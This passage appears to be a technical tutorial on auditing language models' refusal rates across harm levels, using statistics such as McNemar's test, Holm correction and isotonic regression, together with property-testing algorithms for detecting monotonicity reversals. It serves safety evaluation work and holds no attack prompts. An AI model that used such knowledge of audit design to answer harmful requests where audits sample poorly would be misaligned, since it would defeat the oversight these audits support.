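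Their intervals are for the score on that fixed list of tasks. An auditor who only wants to describe a fixed list of requests, and sends all of them, can ignore σ_b². *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) multiplies the between-item variance by 1 − M/N₀, where M is the number of items sampled from a list of N₀. This factor is zero when M equals N₀, so only repeats can then improve the estimate. But most readers want to know how the model handles questions on poisons in general, not just 50 particular ones, and for that the auditor has to include σ_b².

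Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the variation, unless the auditor wants to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a model refuses each mild request 90% of the time and each grave one 60% of the time. If refusal depends on the first word of the answer, the model at temperature 0 would always pick the likelier option and refuse everything, so the 30-point reversal would disappear. Taking the majority label of several runs distorts rates in a similar way. With three runs per request, rates of 60% and 45% would become about 65% and 43%. The auditor should average the runs instead.

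Having the same judge score an answer again is also usually a poor use of money, and adding a second judge is more useful. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three judge models scored 141 answers to safety prompts. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and differences between items in the same hazard category for 20.8%. Noise from asking the same judge again contributed less than 0.5%. Strictness that is the same at every harm level cancels out when levels are compared, but judges' disagreements about particular items, which accounted for another 16.7% of the variance, may not.

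### What 100 repeats per prompt showed

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, used many more repeats. The method, APST, borrows from reliability engineering, which stresses a component until its rare faults appear. Broadwater took 90 prompts from a public safety test, five from each of 18 risk categories, and sent each one to four models 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

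With three runs per prompt at temperature 0, two of the models looked almost equally safe. Google's Gemma 3N E4B had an average safety score of 0.978, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had 0.989. With 100 runs, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides real differences in reliability.

Broadwater's scoring gives 1 for a safe answer, 0.5 for a failure to refuse clearly, and 0 for anything worse. Applying it to the labels from the 100 runs gives Gemma an average of about 0.88, compared with 0.978 from three runs of the same prompts at the same temperature. The number of runs cannot explain all of this difference, since more runs make an average more precise but do not move it in a particular direction. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the three-run average would be at most 0.017, so a difference of about 0.1 is very unlikely to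 be chance. Something else probably differed between the two measurements, such as how the judge labelled the answers.

The share of prompts with no failures also fell for every model, but this is bound to happen with more repeats. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 94% chance of passing all three runs, but only a 13% chance of passing all 100. The failure rates also depend on what counts as a failure. GPT-OSS's failures were mostly gibberish, and if only harmful answers count, the rates are 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS.

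The more useful finding for an audit is that failure rates differed widely between risk categories, and no model had a low rate in all 18. But Broadwater reports rates by category rather than by prompt, and each category contains only five prompts, so one or two of them could produce most of its failures. With a between-request variance of 0.12, five prompts would leave a standard error of at least 15 points for the category, even with unlimited repeats. The 100 runs therefore give a precise failure rate for each prompt but a poor estimate for a whole category such as "fraud" or "weapons".

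### How many requests a comparison needs

If the auditor sends different requests at two harm levels, once each, the number needed per level is

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true refusal rates. For a 5% false alarm rate, counting errors in either direction, z_α/2 is 1.96. For 80% power, z_β is 0.84. The formula is a special case of one that Miller gives for comparing two models.

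An auditor needs about 79 requests per level to tell refusal rates of 60% and 80% apart, and about 1,075 to tell 52% and 58% apart. The second gap is less than a third of the first, and the number of requests grows with the inverse square of the gap. A common variant of the calculation, which assumes equal rates when it sets the false alarm threshold, gives 81 and 1,078. GPT-5.5's dip in RefusalBench was about 6 points, with only 47 prompts per tier.

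An auditor who decided in advance to look only for drops in refusal can use a one-sided test, which replaces 1.96 with 1.64. The numbers then fall to about 62 and 847. The one-sided test is legitimate only if the auditor would have ignored a rise of any size.

These figures assume independent requests, so 27 requests sent three times each are not equivalent to 81. For a fixed number of queries, sending each request k times multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²) is the correlation between two answers to the same request. The earlier variances give ρ = 0.6, so three runs per request multiply the variance by 2.2. Matching the precision of 81 independent requests would take about 180 queries (60 requests with three runs each).

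### Requests that belong together

Answers to different requests can also be correlated. Three wordings of the same question form a *cluster*, as do ten requests that differ only in the name of the poison. If the model refuses one request in a cluster, it will probably refuse the others.

Miller's remedy is a *clustered standard error*. For every two answers in the same cluster, the auditor multiplies their deviations from the overall average and adds these products to the ordinary variance. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. A difference of three ordinary standard errors would therefore be only about one clustered standard error.

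The auditor can also resample whole clusters, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases. For each resample, the auditor draws questions at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and includes all the paraphrases of a question each time it is drawn. Recalculating the result for thousands of resamples shows how much it depends on which questions the audit happened to include.

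Weidener and colleagues found that the individual prompt explained only about 2.2% of the variance in refusals in RefusalBench, but they calculated this across 19 models with very different refusal rates. A single model's answers to the same prompt could be much more alike, so clustering may still matter when testing one model.

### Matched pairs

Comparing matched requests directly can give more power. Suppose an auditor writes 100 pairs of requests, each asking for the same task at a mild and a grave level of harm, and sends every request once. The model refuses both requests in 45 pairs and answers both in 25. In the other 30, it refuses only one request, the mild one in 21 pairs and the grave one in 9.

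The 70 pairs that agree don't show which level the model treats more strictly. If it treated them equally, each disagreeing pair would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of 21 or more heads in 30 tosses is 0.021. This is the one-sided p-value from the exact *McNemar's test*, and it is valid if the auditor fixed the number of pairs in advance.

Analysing the requests in pairs makes the comparison more precise. The model refused 66% of the mild requests and 54% of the grave ones, a drop of 12 points. The standard error of that drop is 6.9 points when the requests are treated as two unrelated groups, and 5.3 points when the pairs are used. Pairing helps because the model tends to refuse some tasks at both levels and answer others at both levels. It would not help if the refusal probabilities of the two requests in a pair were unrelated.

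Pairing also makes repeats more valuable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that variation between runs was usually larger than variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging many answers per question typically cut the standard error of a paired difference from 4 points to 1 or 2.

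Wang pairs two models' answers to one question, whereas the auditor pairs two requests to one model, so the gain may be smaller. The gain also depends on having a fixed set of questions. If preparing new pairs takes no queries, one run per request is still best. If preparing each request takes c queries, the best number of runs per request, k, becomes √(cσ_w²/(σ_b²(1 − r))), where r is the correlation between the refusal probabilities of the two requests in a pair. With r = 0.75 and the earlier figures, k rises from 3.7 to 7.3.

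McNemar's test needs a single label per request. With repeats, the auditor can instead average the differences in refusal rate within each pair. To get a p-value, they randomly flip the sign of each difference, repeat this thousands of times, and count how often the average drop is at least as large as the observed one.

### Correcting for several comparisons

A scale with four levels has three pairs of neighbouring levels. If the auditor tests each pair at a 5% false alarm rate and the true rates are all equal, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach about 14%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving a threshold of 0.0167 for each. The p-value of 0.021 from the matched pairs is above this threshold, so it no longer counts as evidence of a reversal. If 22 of the 30 pairs were reversed instead of 21, the p-value would be 0.008, which is below the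 threshold.

Holm's method controls the same risk as Bonferroni and is never less powerful. The auditor sorts the three p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, stopping at the first that fails. A p-value of 0.021 fails if it is the smallest of the three, because 0.05/3 is about 0.017. If another comparison had a p-value of 0.01, the 0.021 would be compared with 0.025 instead and would pass.

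The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reversals the auditor reports, rather than the chance of any false alarm. This suits a first screening of many topics if the auditor plans to retest whatever it finds. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers both Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg. It corrects for every comparison the user ran, so reporting only the interesting ones doesn't weaken the correction. An auditor of harm levels should also count every comparison run.

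For scales of three to six levels, the table shows roughly how large a drop in refusal rate between neighbouring levels must be to have an 80% chance of being detected. It assumes 300 queries, each with a different request, refusal rates near one half, and one-sided tests without matched pairs.

| Harm levels | Requests per level | Neighbouring pairs | Detectable drop, uncorrected | Detectable drop, Bonferroni |
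|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 2 | 18 points | 20 points |
| 4 | 75 | 3 | 20 points | 24 points |
| 5 | 60 | 4 | 23 points | 28 points |
| 6 | 50 | 5 | 25 points | 32 points |

Unless the auditor expects a very large reversal, three or four levels are about the most that 300 queries can support.

### Testing all the levels together

Testing only neighbouring harm levels can miss a gradual decline in refusals. Suppose a model receives 75 requests at each of four levels and refuses 72%, 64%, 56% and 48% of them as harm rises. Each 8-point drop has a one-sided p-value of about 0.15, so none is convincing by itself, even though the refusal rate falls by 24 points from the least harmful level to the most harmful.

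A test of the whole sequence can use this evidence. It starts with *isotonic regression*, which finds the sequence of rates that never falls and is closest to the observed rates. The auditor goes through the levels from mild to grave. Whenever a rate is lower than the one before it, they replace both with their average, weighted by the number of requests. If this average is lower than the rate at the preceding level, they merge that level as well. In this example, all four levels merge into a single rate of 60%.

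An *order-restricted test* then measures how far the observed rates are from this fitted sequence. For each level, the auditor squares the difference between the observed and fitted rates, multiplies the square by the number of requests, and divides by p(1 − p), where p is the fitted rate. The sum over the levels is 10.0 here.

The p-value is the probability that a model with no reversal would produce a sum at least this large by chance. The usual calculation assumes equal true rates at every level, because a monotone model is most likely to show accidental drops when its rates are flat. Under that assumption, the sum follows a known mixture of chi-squared distributions, and a sum of 10.0 gives a p-value of about 0.008. This one test covers the whole scale, so it needs no further correction.

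The most common way to analyse ordered groups is a *trend test*, such as the Cochran–Armitage test, which checks whether the rates rise or fall overall along a straight line. It would also detect the steady decline, but it can miss a local reversal. Suppose the refusal rates at the four levels are 32%, 64%, 44% and 80%. The rate falls by 20 percentage points between the second and third levels, but a test for an upward trend still gives a p-value below one in a million. An auditor might therefore report that refusals increase with harm, which is true on average but leaves out the drop.

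For these rates, isotonic regression merges the middle two levels at 54% and leaves the other two unchanged. The order-restricted test gives a p-value of about 0.05. Comparing the middle two levels alone gives 0.007, or 0.021 after multiplying by three for the Bonferroni correction. The separate comparisons give the lower p-value here because the whole reversal lies between two neighbouring levels. The order-restricted test is also too conservative, since it allows for all four rates being equal, which is implausible when they range from 32% to 80%.

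The choice of test therefore depends on the kind of reversal the auditor is worried about. The order-restricted test is better at detecting a decline spread over several levels, while corrected comparisons of neighbours are better at detecting one sharp drop. The auditor has to choose before seeing the answers, or treat the two analyses as extra comparisons and correct for both. In either case, they should publish the observed rates, because the isotonic fit removes every reversal and a chart of the fit alone would hide them.

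### Intervals for small samples

The sample-size formulas and most of the standard errors above rely on the *central limit theorem*, under which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that relying on it is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred observations. In their simulations, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

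The problem is easy to see when rates are close to 100%. If a model refuses 18 of 20 grave requests, the usual 95% interval runs from 77% to 103%, but a rate can't exceed 100%. The *Wilson interval*, which tests each possible true rate against the data, runs from 70% to 97%. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* guarantees at least 95% coverage, but is often wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every refusal rate as equally likely. After S refusals in N requests, the Bayesian distribution for the refusal rate is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S.

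The Bayesian method also works for the difference between two levels. Suppose the model refuses 20 of 25 mild requests and 15 of 25 grave ones. The auditor draws thousands of random values from the Beta distribution for each level and subtracts the grave values from the mild ones. About 93% of the differences show a higher refusal rate for mild requests, but the middle 95% range from roughly −5 to 42 percentage points. The results suggest a reversal but don't rule out equal rates. The 93% figure also assumes that every refusal rate was equally likely before testing, which an auditor who trusts the developer's training might reject.

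With 150 requests at a level and a refusal rate near 60%, the Wilson and usual intervals differ by less than half a point at either end, so the choice barely matters. The choice of interval matters more when observations come in clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate had the right coverage at every sample size. An auditor who runs five requests 100 times each needs such a model, because the data count as five clusters, not 500 observations.

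## Finding a reversal on a long harm scale with few queries

An auditor who groups requests into three or four harm levels cannot detect a reversal within a level. Suppose the auditor instead ranks 1,000 requests individually, from 1 (least harmful) to 1,000 (most harmful), and can score 300 answers. Any of the 499,500 pairs of requests could be a reversal, but 300 answers let the auditor compare at most 44,850 of them.

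The relevant theory is *property testing*, a branch of computer science that studies how to check a large object by reading a small part of it. Computer scientists developed its methods for ordered lists to check things like the output of sorting programs, so applying them to a model's refusals is an illustration, not an established practice. The methods assume that each request has a fixed safety score, which the auditor learns with one query. This assumption often fails for language models, and testing then takes considerably more queries, but the basic results are easier to follow if we assume it holds.

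### Distance from monotone

No method can rule out every reversal on a long scale with few queries. If only the scores at ranks 640 and 641 are swapped, the auditor has to query both to notice, and 300 random queries include both only 9% of the time. Property testing therefore addresses an easier problem, which is to distinguish monotone scores from scores that are far from monotone.

The *distance from monotone*, ε, is the smallest fraction of scores that would have to change to remove every reversal. For example, ten requests ordered from least to most harmful might score 20, 35, 30, 50, 55, 90, 60, 70, 80 and 95. These scores contain four reversed pairs: 35 with 30, and 90 with each of 60, 70 and 80. Changing the 35 to 25 and the 90 to 58 would remove all four, and no single change would, so ε is 2/10, or 0.2.

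Deleting those two scores would also leave the others in order. *Testing forbidden order-pattern properties on hypergrids* (Chandramouleeswaran, Newman and colleagues, 2025) notes that changing scores and deleting them give the same distance from monotone. The distance is therefore the share of requests outside the longest sequence of scores already in order.

The auditor chooses a value of ε before testing. Goldreich's *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing* (2016) requires a tester to accept every monotone sequence with probability at least 2/3, and to reject every sequence further than ε from monotone with probability at least 2/3. The tester may give either answer for sequences in between. Repeating the test can raise these probabilities as close to 1 as the auditor likes. A tester has *one-sided error* if it never rejects a monotone sequence. Rejecting only after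 finding a reversal guarantees this, and the auditor can then publish the reversal.

The distance gives every request equal weight, however harmful it is. Suppose a model answers the lower half of the scale and refuses the upper half, except that it answers the five most harmful requests. Its distance from monotone is only 0.005. An auditor who worries about the top of the scale should query the top directly, which takes five queries here.

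### Two obvious designs that fail

The simplest design is to pick a random rank, query that request and the next one up, and check their order. Suppose the scores at ranks 1 to 500 run from 501 to 1,000, and the scores at ranks 501 to 1,000 run from 1 to 500. Half the scores would have to change for scores to rise with rank across the whole scale, but only one of the 999 neighbouring pairs is reversed, the one at ranks 500 and 501. An auditor who spends all 300 queries on 150 random neighbouring pairs has a 15% chance of finding it.

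Comparing random pairs from anywhere on the scale would expose that fault within a few queries, because about half of all pairs are reversed. But this method usually misses the problem when the model misorders only neighbouring items. Suppose the scores run 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, up to 1,000, 999. Half the scores would again have to change to remove every reversal, but only one pair in 999 is reversed, so 150 random pairs have just a 14% chance of including one.

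Ergün, Kannan and colleagues (1999) point out in *Spot-Checkers* that each design fails on some sequences, and Rubinfeld and Tam (2024) give nearly the same two examples in *Lecture 13* of an MIT course. A reliable design has to compare requests that are close together, far apart and at all distances in between.

### The binary-search tester

Ergün and colleagues' solution relies on *binary search*. One can find a word in a dictionary this way by opening it in the middle, then in the middle of the half that must contain the word, and so on. An auditor can use binary search as follows.

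1. Pick a rank at random and query that request. This is the start.
2. Query the request in the middle of the scale and compare its score with the start's. If the more harmful of the two has the lower score, report a reversal.
3. Keep the half of the scale that contains the start, query the request in the middle of that half, and compare it with the start in the same way. Continue until the middle request is the start itself.
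4. Repeat from new random starts, and accept if no search finds a reversal.

Starting from rank 700, for example, the search visits ranks 500, 750, 625, 687, 718, 702, 694 and 698 before it reaches 700. The auditor therefore compares the starting request with others between 2 and 200 ranks away. Each step halves the remaining range, so a search takes at most 10 queries on a scale of 1,000 ranks and 20 on a scale of a million.

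In Ergün and colleagues' original version, the scores determine where the search goes next. Goldreich (2016), in *Lecture Notes on Testing Monotonicity*, observes that the starting request's rank determines the correct path, so the auditor can list all the requests in advance and send them in one batch. *Optimal Unateness Testers for Real-Valued Functions* (2017) also compares the requests in a search with each other, which requires no extra queries and can find reversals that comparisons with the starting request alone would miss.

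The test now quickly finds a reversal in both earlier examples. In the first, the middle request has a score of 1,000, so every start above rank 500 reveals a reversal at the first comparison. In the second, one request in each swapped pair lies on the search path to the other, so starting from the other reveals the swap. In both examples, half of all starts find a reversal, so five starts find at least one 97% of the time.

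This works for any scores. To prove it, let f(i) be the score at rank i, and call a rank *good* if a search that starts there finds no reversal. Suppose i and j are any two good ranks, with i below j. Their searches visit the same middle requests until they reach a rank p that separates them, with i ≤ p ≤ j. The search from i found no reversal between i and p, so f(i) ≤ f(p). The search from j found none between p and j, so f(p) ≤ f(j). Therefore f(i) ≤ f(j), so the scores at all the good ranks are in order.

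To put the whole scale in order, one would only have to change the scores at the bad ranks, for instance by copying the score of the nearest good rank below (or above, if there is none below). If at least a fraction ε of the scores must change, at least a fraction ε of the ranks must therefore be bad. The chance that k random starts all miss the bad ranks is at most (1 − ε)^k, which is less than e^(−εk). To keep the chance of a miss below δ, the auditor needs

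k = (1/ε) ln(1/δ)

starts. With ε = 0.1 and 95% detection, this comes to 30 starts, or at most 300 queries for 1,000 requests and 600 for a million.

The actual number of queries is lower, because searches from different starts share their first few steps. If scores are fixed, the auditor needs to send each request only once. On average, thirty searches use about 130 different requests on a scale of 1,000 and about 425 on a scale of a million.

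Sometimes a judge can identify the safer of two answers but cannot score them reliably. For this case, Goldreich analyses a version that compares the start with one randomly chosen request from its search path. Each comparison finds a reversal with probability at least ε/⌈log₂ n⌉, which is 1% for 1,000 requests and ε = 0.1. The auditor would need about 300 comparisons for a 95% chance of finding one.

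### Why no tester can do much better

Doubling the length n of the scale adds one query to each search, so the number of queries grows with log n. Ergün and colleagues proved that this growth is unavoidable for testers that use only the order of the scores. As Belovs (2018) explains in *Adaptive Lower Bound for Testing Monotonicity on the Line*, Fischer later extended the result to testers that use the scores themselves, but his proof requires an enormous range of possible scores. Belovs found a more direct proof that needs a much smaller range.

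The idea is that a fault can occur at many different distances, and the auditor does not know which. With eight requests, the scores might be

- 5, 6, 7, 8, 1, 2, 3, 4
- 3, 4, 1, 2, 7, 8, 5, 6
- 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7

Each sequence comes from halving the scale repeatedly and swapping the two halves of every block at one stage. The only pairs in the wrong order are those that share a block until that stage and then fall into different halves, so the auditor must query both requests in such a pair to see the fault. Belovs proves that q requests can contain revealing pairs for at most q − 1 stages. The number of queries therefore has to grow with the number of stages, which is ten for a scale of 1,024 requests and about twenty for a scale of a million. Belovs also spaces the scores randomly, so that a single score does not reveal which rank it should have.

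Belovs shows that a tester needs at least on the order of log(εn)/ε queries when ε is at most 1/2, εn is at least 2, and the scores can take enough different values. This holds even if the tester chooses each query based on earlier answers and sometimes rejects a monotone sequence. Adaptive queries would therefore reduce the number needed by at most a constant factor.

Belovs also gives a tester that achieves this rate. It compares each start only with requests up to roughly εn ranks away, because a sequence at distance ε always has many reversed pairs within that range. This saves queries when ε is close to 1/n. For 1,000 requests and ε = 0.1, however, the proof guarantees 95% detection only at about 1,000 queries, which is enough to test every request on the scale.

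Belovs cites a tester by Pallavoor and colleagues whose query count grows with the logarithm of the number of different scores that occur. If a judge rates answers from 1 to 5, at most five scores can occur, so the query count no longer depends on how many requests are on the harm scale.

### Reading randomly sampled logs

An auditor who can only read a random sample of a provider's logs can't use binary search. The best they can do is compare every sampled request with every other. Suppose each log entry is equally likely to be any request on the scale, and the auditor knows each request's rank.

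Goldreich shows that a sequence at distance ε contains at least εn/2 reversed pairs that have no request in common. If we remove reversed pairs one at a time until none is left, the remaining scores are in order. We must therefore have removed at least εn requests, which make up at least εn/2 pairs. With 1,000 requests and ε = 0.1, there are at least 50 such pairs. A random sample of 242 requests contains both members of at least one such pair 95% of the time.

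At this length, random sampling is a reasonable alternative to binary search. It becomes much worse on longer scales because the sample has to grow with √n, a rate that Rubinfeld and Tam derive from the example of swapped neighbours. By the same argument, an auditor would need about 7,750 random requests on a scale of a million. Even if 100,000 pairs of neighbours have swapped scores, the auditor would need about 5,500, while binary search would need at most 600.

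Real logs are also far from uniform. If nearly all the traffic is harmless, a random sample may contain almost nothing from the upper end of the scale, and neither calculation would apply.

### Refuse-or-answer labels

The problem is much easier if the auditor records only whether the model refused. A monotone model then answers every request up to some rank and refuses every request above it. The University of Pennsylvania's *Testing Sortedness*, a set of lecture notes, proves that

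(2/ε) ln(2/δ)

random queries are enough, however long the scale is. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 74.

The proof can be followed on a scale of 1,000 requests where at least 100 labels would have to change to remove all reversals. The model must have refused at least 100 requests and answered at least 100, because otherwise removing all reversals by changing every label of the rarer kind would take fewer than 100 changes. Each of the 50 least harmful requests that it refused is less harmful than any of the 50 most harmful requests that it answered.

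Suppose this were false, and let i be the highest rank in the refused group. Exactly 49 refusals lie below i, and so does at least one member of the answered group. Since the answered group consists of the most harmful answered requests, it contains every answer above i, so there are at most 49 such answers. Changing the 49 refusals below i and the answers above it would put the labels in order with at most 98 changes, which contradicts the assumption that at least 100 are needed.

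Any sample that includes a request from each group therefore contains a reversal. The chance that 74 random queries miss a particular group of 50 is 0.95^74, or 2.2%, so the chance of missing at least one of the two groups is at most 4.5%. Since the queries are random, sampled logs work as well as new requests.

Goldreich's introductory notes give a variant that starts with evenly spaced queries, 20 of them for ε = 0.1. If these queries show no reversal, they narrow down where the model switches from answering to refusing. Another 59 random queries then give a 95% chance of detection. The total of 79 is slightly higher, but the auditor also learns roughly where the switch occurs.

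The table gives the number of queries that is enough for 95% detection when scores are fixed and ε = 0.1.

| What the auditor records | How they choose requests | 1,000 requests | 1,000,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores with many values | Binary search | At most 300 | At most 600 |
| Scores with many values | At random | 242 | About 7,750 |
| Refused or answered | At random | 74 | 74 |

The 74 random queries also work for scores between 0 and 1 if the auditor measures distance by how much the scores have to change on average, rather than by how many have to change. Lecture slides by Sofya Raskhodnikova of Boston University give a number of queries proportional to 1/ε for this measure, whatever the length of the scale.

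The reason is that any cut-off turns the scores into labels, with scores at or above it counted as refusals and scores below it as answers. Averaging these labels over all cut-offs between 0 and 1 gives back the scores. If every set of labels were less than 0.1 from monotone, we could make each set monotone and average the results to get monotone scores, with an average change of less than 0.1. So if the scores need an average change of at least 0.1 to become monotone, at least one cut-off must give labels at distance 0.1 or more. The 74 queries will probably find a reversal in those labels, which is also a reversal in the scores.

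Tiny reversals barely count under this measure. If the scores in the two earlier examples are divided by 1,000, the swapped neighbours need an average change of only 0.0005, while the swapped halves need 0.25. For a safety audit, this measure may better reflect how serious the two faults are.

### What random answers do to a tester

All these testers reject as soon as they find one reversal, which makes them unsuitable for answers that vary between runs. Suppose a model's refusal probability rises in a straight line from 0 for the least harmful request to 1 for the most harmful, so the refusal rate is monotone. If the auditor sends 74 random requests once each, there are 2,701 pairs to compare, and in about one pair in 12 the model will refuse the milder request and answer the more harmful one. That produces about 225 apparent reversals, so the tester will almost certainly reject.

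The tester's result is correct for the labels it read, since on a long scale about a quarter of the labels from a single run would have to change to put them in order. But the auditor wants to know the model's refusal rate, and a single label is a poor estimate of it.

Making the model less random helps only a little. Larsen found that 5 to 12% of requests had unstable labels even at temperature 0. At that rate, a sample of 74 would include about four to nine of these requests, and any one of them could produce a false reversal.

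The auditor could instead estimate each request's refusal rate and compare the estimates, but this takes far more queries. Goldreich's introductory notes show that estimating an average to within ε takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², whereas the testers for fixed labels need a number proportional to 1/ε.

Suppose the auditor wants to estimate the refusal rates of 200 requests, with 95% confidence that every estimate is within 0.1 of the true rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate from m independent runs is off by more than 0.1 with probability at most 2e^(−0.02m). A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% risk of error equally among the 200 requests, which allows 0.025% for each. This requires about 450 runs per request, or 90,000 queries in all.

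Even these estimates would be too imprecise to find modest reversals. Two of them could each be off by 10 percentage points in opposite directions, so the auditor could trust an observed drop only if it were more than 20 points. The auditor could be confident of observing such a drop only if the true drop were more than 40 points.

### When pooling is better

Pooling requests into levels takes fewer queries because the auditor doesn't need to know the refusal rate of any single request. With 1,000 ranked requests, the auditor could form four levels of 250 and send 75 different requests from each. The model whose refusal probability rises in a straight line would have rates of about 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5%, so it would almost certainly pass.

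Pooling also detects broad reversals. Suppose the refusal probability rose from 50% to 100% over the milder half of the scale, then dropped to 0 and rose to 50% over the graver half. The rates for the four levels would be about 62.5%, 87.5%, 12.5% and 37.5%, and 300 queries would easily be enough to detect the 75-point drop between the second and third levels.

A reversal much narrower than a level can go unnoticed. Suppose a model refuses 80% of requests everywhere on the scale except in a stretch of 50, where it refuses only 20%. The average refusal rate for a level containing that stretch would be 12 points lower than for the other levels, half the drop that a test with four levels and 300 queries can reliably detect. An auditor who suspected those 50 requests in advance could make them a separate level.

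Pooling cannot detect a reversal between adjacent requests, but this rarely matters much. People who rank 1,000 requests by harm are unlikely to agree on the order of ranks 640 and 641, so a reversal there may reflect the ranking more than the model.

For a chatbot with variable answers and a budget of a few hundred queries, pooling is therefore nearly always the better choice. Binary search is better suited to a system that always gives the same request the same score, such as a moderation filter that returns a probability of harm. Even then, the raters must be able to defend the detailed order of the requests.

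### Allowing for a few misplaced scores

Any long ranking will contain mistakes, so an auditor may want to overlook a few reversals even when scores are fixed. A *tolerant tester* has a lower and an upper limit on a sequence's distance from monotone. It must accept any sequence at or below the lower limit and reject any at or above the upper limit, each with probability at least 2/3. Goldreich writes in his introductory notes that tolerant testing may be a better fit when nearly correct objects are good enough, but may also be harder.

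The binary-search tester is not tolerant. Suppose the only wrong score is at rank 500, and it is higher than every other score on the scale. The distance from monotone is 0.001. But every search that starts above rank 500 compares its start with that request and finds a reversal, so half of all starts fail, and a tester that uses 30 starts is almost certain to reject the scale. For the same reason, the share of failed searches can be a very poor estimate of the distance.

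Choosing the splitting points at random makes a single mistake less damaging. *New Sublinear Algorithms and Lower Bounds for LIS Estimation* (2020) discusses a randomised binary search whose expected length still grows only with log n. The earlier proof still applies, because it does not depend on where the search splits the scale. If the auditor chooses new splitting points for each search, the wrong score at rank 500 causes only about 0.7% of searches to fail, and the chance that a test of 30 searches rejects falls to just under 20%. But an average search on 1,000 requests then takes about 12 queries instead of 9.

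Tolerant testing is simpler with refuse-or-answer labels. The distance from monotone is the smallest share of labels that disagree with a rule "answer up to rank t and refuse everything above it". The auditor takes a random sample, finds the t that fits it best, and estimates the distance as the share of sampled labels that disagree with that rule. This estimate is slightly too low on average, because the auditor chose t to fit the sample. The number of queries needed depends on the gap between the two limits, not on the length of the scale. A few hundred are enough to distinguish a distance of 0.05 from 0.15.

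When scores can take many values, the auditor has to estimate the length of the longest sequence that is already in order. This is harder because no single cut-off describes a monotone sequence.

Tolerance does not solve the problem of random answers. The labels from the model with a steadily rising refusal rate have a distance of about 0.25, so a tester that rejects at 0.15 would still reject it. Raising the lower limit to 0.25 would let the tester accept that model, but the tester would also have to accept one that always answers the 200 most harmful of 1,000 requests, refuses the 300 below them and answers the rest.

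## Testing several attributes at once and patterns longer than one reversal

A model's refusals may depend on more than how harmful a request is. Suppose an auditor sorts requests by harm and by *operational detail*, which is how much practical instruction they ask for. The model refuses 40% of mild requests for general information, 80% of mild requests for step-by-step instructions, and 60% of grave requests of either kind. With equal numbers of both kinds at each harm level, the refusal rate is 60% at both levels, so an auditor who tested harm alone would find nothing wrong. But among requests for step-by-step instructions, the rate falls from 80% to 60% as harm rises.

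An auditor can look for reversals like this by arranging the requests in a grid, with harm along one side and detail along the other.

### Which requests can be compared

On a grid, one request outranks another only if it is at least as high on both attributes and higher on at least one. For example, a request for a step-by-step plan to launder money outranks a general question about how laundering works, because the crime is the same but the plan requires more detail. The laundering plan also outranks a step-by-step plan to keep cash deposits below the reporting threshold, which is a lesser offence. The general question and the deposit plan are *incomparable*, because the question involves a graver crime but the plan requires more detail. A model can refuse either more often without creating a reversal.

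In a 30 by 30 grid with one request in each cell, 47% of the 404,550 pairs of requests are incomparable. Adding a third attribute, also in 30 steps, raises the share to 72%.

The auditor could make every pair comparable by adding the harm and detail ratings into a single score, but this assumes that one step of detail matters as much as one step of harm. A different weighting would change the order of many pairs, so some of the reversals on the combined scale would depend only on the choice of weights.

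### Choosing a direction for each attribute

A grid test also assumes that refusals should never fall as either attribute rises, and the auditor has to justify this separately for each attribute. The argument for operational detail is that complete instructions are more useful to a criminal than an overview. This is reasonable for most crimes but weaker for laboratory work, where a precise technical request may suggest that the user is a professional.

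It is harder to choose which direction to test for the user's stated occupation. If someone asking about lethal doses claims to be a nurse, one developer may want the model to refuse less often, while another may want it to ignore a claim it cannot check. A model that ignores the claim passes a test in either direction, because a flat refusal rate has no reversals. A model that refuses more often when users claim to be nurses passes or fails depending on which direction the auditor chose.

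If the auditor expects refusals to fall along an attribute, they can reverse the order of its steps and use the same tests. If they can't justify expecting either direction, they can test whether the model is at least consistent. A function is *unate* if each attribute has one direction, up or down, that holds across the whole grid. *Optimal Unateness Testers for Real-Valued Functions* gives testers that look for two pairs of requests. The requests within each pair differ only in one attribute, which is the same for both pairs, and the score rises in one pair and falls in the other. These testers could catch a model that refuses nurses less than other users on questions about poisons but more on questions about medicines. However, a model that refused less at every step up in harm would also be unate, so the auditor should still test whether refusals fall as harm increases.

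For attributes with only two values, such as whether the user claims to be a nurse, the adaptive version of this tester needs 40d/ε queries on average, where d is the number of attributes. With ε = 0.1 and fewer than 13 attributes, testing every combination would take fewer queries.

### The cost of testing a grid

For numerical scores on a grid with d attributes and n steps per attribute, testing for reversals takes

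Θ(d log n / ε)

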